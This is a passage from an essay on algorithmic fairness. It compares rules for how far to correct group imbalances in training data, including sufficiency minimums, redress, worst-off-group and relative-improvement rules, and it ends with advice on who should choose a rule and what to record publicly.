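*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) removes the need for recorded group membership. Its program learns how to divide people into groups while training a model for each group. This helps when, for example, a hospital can't share patients' ethnicity. But the fairness guarantee then applies to the groups the program found, which may not match any group that people care about. Older women could be spread across several of those groups and do worse overall without violating the guarantee.

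### Enough for everyone

A minimum standard requires only that every group be served well enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a similar idea about money in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that comparing themselves with others distracts people from working out what they need. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommended minimum rates for a more practical reason, to avoid levelling down.

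How far to correct depends heavily on the maximum loss chosen. In the 10% example, a maximum loss of 10 requires no shift from the matched mix, a maximum of 4 requires a minority share of 25%, and a maximum of 2.5 requires 40%. No division of the data can bring both groups' losses below 2.

Critics such as the philosopher Paula Casal object that large inequalities can be unfair even when everyone reaches the minimum. If the maximum allowed loss were 10, the matched mix would pass, and the minority's loss could remain nine times the majority's. The best reply is to base the minimum on the harm that errors do. A benefits office could require that its model wrongly flag no group more often than a careful official would. If large inequalities between groups that meet this minimum still do serious harm, the office has set it too low.

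A minimum standard is harder to apply when there aren't enough resources for everyone to meet it. Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, with only 40 units available. Sharing the units equally would kill everyone, but giving five each to eight people could save those eight. If the standard is a maximum loss of 1.5, a group needs two-thirds of the data to meet it, so only one group can. The same reasoning would favour the majority because it has more people. A minimum standard therefore needs a second rule for cases where some group can't meet it. The simplest is not to use the system on that group.

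### Redress

The rules so far depend only on how well a system serves people now. Corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, requires the wrongdoer to restore what the victim lost. As a stopping rule, it means correcting until the harmed group is where it would have been without the wrong.

In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang argue that the usual fairness methods treat society as already fair apart from errors in the program. They propose designing systems to repair inequality and abandoning some systems. Wonyoung So and colleagues apply similar reasoning to mortgages in *Beyond Fairness* (2022). A lender's program treats an applicant's wealth as a plain fact, but decades of housing discrimination kept Black families in the United States from building wealth. Refusing a poorer applicant can therefore look fair while repeating the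 effect of that discrimination. *Beyond Fairness* also estimates the cost of housing reparations through lending.

This argument is strong for lending, where the old wrong and the new decision concern the same thing, but weaker where they concern different things. A more accurate face-matching program does nothing to compensate someone whose grandparents were refused a mortgage. Correction may also benefit people other than those who suffered, and reduce accuracy for people who wronged nobody. Jeremy Waldron added in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can weaken old claims.

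Defenders of redress can answer that institutions outlive people and can remain responsible for what they did. They can also limit the rule to wrongs that someone has measured, as US courts do. Suppose a minority supplies 2% of a dataset because the collectors turned its members away, and would otherwise have supplied 10%. Redress would then raise its share to 10% and no further. One of the other rules would have to justify 25% or 50%. People harmed by the old model's errors may be owed more, but an apology or money would reach them more reliably than a better model, which helps future users.

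### Fidelity in pictures

The most natural rule for image generators is to follow the request and any known historical facts about its subject, and to vary only what these leave open. This respects the user's choices and avoids misleading viewers.

The rule shows where variety must stop but not how much to provide before that point, so an open request such as "a doctor" needs another rule. Matching the population is more useful for these requests than for training data, though the developer still has to choose which population.

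Correction should also allow for chance variation. If a generator is set to draw 60% of doctors as men, and draws each one independently, a hundred pictures will usually contain between 50 and 70 men. A result of 65 is no reason for further correction, and neither is a single request for four pictures that returns four men, which happens about 13% of the time.

### When one group's task stays harder

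More data can't solve every problem. Suppose poor lighting adds 3 to the minority's loss, however many photographs the developer collects. Minimizing average error still gives the minority 25% of the data, because the extra 3 is the same in every mix. The worst-off-group rule now gives it 77%, which leaves both groups with a loss of about 4.3, compared with an average of 1.9 at a 25% share. A maximum loss of 2.5 is impossible for the minority, because the lighting alone adds 3. As Martinez and colleagues point out, equality in such cases requires either better inputs, such as a camera that works in poor light, or deliberately worse results for the other group.

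Their experiments also show that the group a model serves worst is not always the disadvantaged one. On US census data, an ordinary model's predictions of who had a high income were 92.3% accurate for women and 80.5% accurate for men. The worst-off-group rule therefore favoured men. The method raised men's accuracy to 81.0% and lowered women's to 91.9%.

A possible solution is to measure how far each group's result falls short of the best it could get if the developer trained for that group alone. In the lighting example, these shortfalls are equal at a 50% share, a far more reasonable answer than 77%. But comparing shortfalls can fail badly when groups have very different amounts to gain.

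Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted workers' incomes in North Dakota from age alone. Age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. A model that made the largest shortfall as small as possible achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but for white workers it was worse than guessing the average income for everybody.

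Han and colleagues suggest equalising the fraction of the possible improvement that each group gets:

fraction = (baseline loss − actual loss) / (baseline loss − best possible loss)

In North Dakota, this gave both groups 57%. No group can end up below the baseline if the baseline is one of the available models. The problem is common, since only 27% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature examined had two groups with similar amounts to gain.

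The minority share also depends on the baseline. In the original 10% example, it is 50% if the baseline is a guess that is equally bad for both groups, and about 20% if the baseline is last year's half-sized system. Han and colleagues recommend a simple guess and advise against a baseline that already balances one group against another, as last year's system does. Their advice makes the choice less arbitrary but weakens the no-harm guarantee, because almost any useful system beats a simple guess.

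### More than two groups

Adding groups makes every standard harder to meet. Suppose three equally difficult groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the public. Minimizing average error gives them about 59%, 26% and 15% of the data. The worst-off-group rule gives each group a third of the data and a loss of 3. Limiting each group's loss to 2.5 would require 40% of the current dataset per group, or 120% in all, so the dataset would have to grow by a fifth. With two such groups, the same limit would require only 80% of the current dataset.

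Narrowing the gap between groups also becomes a less reliable guide. Martinez and colleagues note that with three groups, an efficient change can shrink the gap and still hurt the worst-served group. If three groups have error rates of 1%, 4% and 5%, a change to 3%, 3% and 5.5% narrows the largest gap from 4 points to 2.5, but only the middle group gains.

The two smaller groups can also compete with each other, so a general commitment to disadvantaged groups doesn't settle who should get new data. Say the company can afford new examples equal to 10% of the original dataset, and both groups are disadvantaged. The worst-off-group rule gives all of them to the 5% group, which brings both groups' losses to 6.7. Minimizing average error gives about 60% of them to the 5% group and 40% to the 15% group, for losses of 9.1 and 5.3. The no-harm rule allows either split, since neither makes any group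 worse off. Under redress, the split depends on what happened to each group.

Because people belong to several groups at once, developers have to choose which groupings to check. Ustun and colleagues found that separate models for men and women could harm smaller groups defined by sex, immigration status and marital status together. Their method tests every such combination, and on one dataset it trained nine models for 12 groups. But to guarantee a difference in accuracy half as large, a developer needs about four times as many people from each group, so no developer can promise much to every possible combination.

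### Who should choose, and when to retreat

A developer who has already seen the results can find a respectable principle in the opening table to justify almost any share between 10% and 50%. Whoever chooses the rule should therefore choose it before training and write down the measure, the baseline and the stopping point.

Engineers can calculate the trade-offs of each rule, but that gives them no special authority to choose one. Martinez and colleagues leave the choice between their model and exact equality to policymakers. For a public service, elected officials who answer for the results should decide, after hearing from the people the system will judge. Those people may reject every version, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, so the options should include not using the system. A company with users in many countries has no electorate. Laws can set minimum standards for it, and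 if it publishes the rules it chooses beyond those, outsiders can at least object.

Officials should also try a rule on realistic data before they adopt it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* shows that some reasonable-sounding rules can have absurd results. If the applicants a lender accepts from each group must include the same proportion of good borrowers, its most profitable policy can be to accept one group's least promising applicants and refuse its best.

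A useful public record would include:

- the groups and combinations of groups the developer checked, and those it didn't;
- each group's share of the data and of the people served;
- the measure, baseline and stopping rule, with the reasons for choosing them;
- results for every group before and after the correction, including the groups that lost, with margins of error;
- the results that would lead the developer to change the correction.

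The last item matters because a correction of the right size can become too large even if nobody changes it. Suppose the minority's photographs were once four times as hard to learn from (σ² was four times as large), so that a 40% share gave the lowest average loss. If better cameras remove that difference, the best share drops to 25%. The system can also change the people it judges, for instance by giving some of them loans that let them build a credit record. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* shows that a correction aimed at equality keeps narrowing the gap after release only as long as the disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the other.

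A public body should therefore be able to reduce or remove a correction based on checks after release, but it shouldn't do so after every fluctuation in the results. Amsterdam's pilot had about 1,600 applicants in all. If its model wrongly flagged about 10% of men, the city would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between men and women as large as the one reported. A city that changed its weights after every such result would mostly be reacting to chance.

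A better test is to run the corrected and uncorrected versions on the same new cases. If the correction is too large, the developer should usually reduce it instead of removing it, since the original bias may remain. Reducing a correction to training data rarely requires deleting data, because the developer can focus the next round of collection on the groups that fell behind.
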